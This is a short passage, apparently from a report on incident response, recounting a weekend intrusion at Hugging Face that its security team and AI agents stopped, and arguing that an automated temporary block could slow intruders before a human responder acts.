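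Hugging Face faced that situation in July. The main attack fell on a weekend, when fewer people are usually at work. The company's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it first disclosed its part in the attack. But by then the intruders had spread across several groups of servers and taken passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other repairs, an improved alert system that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

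Even with a quicker alert, an intruder could keep working in the minutes before the responder was ready to act. A temporary block, the easiest of IRON's named actions to automate, could slow the intruder during those minutes.
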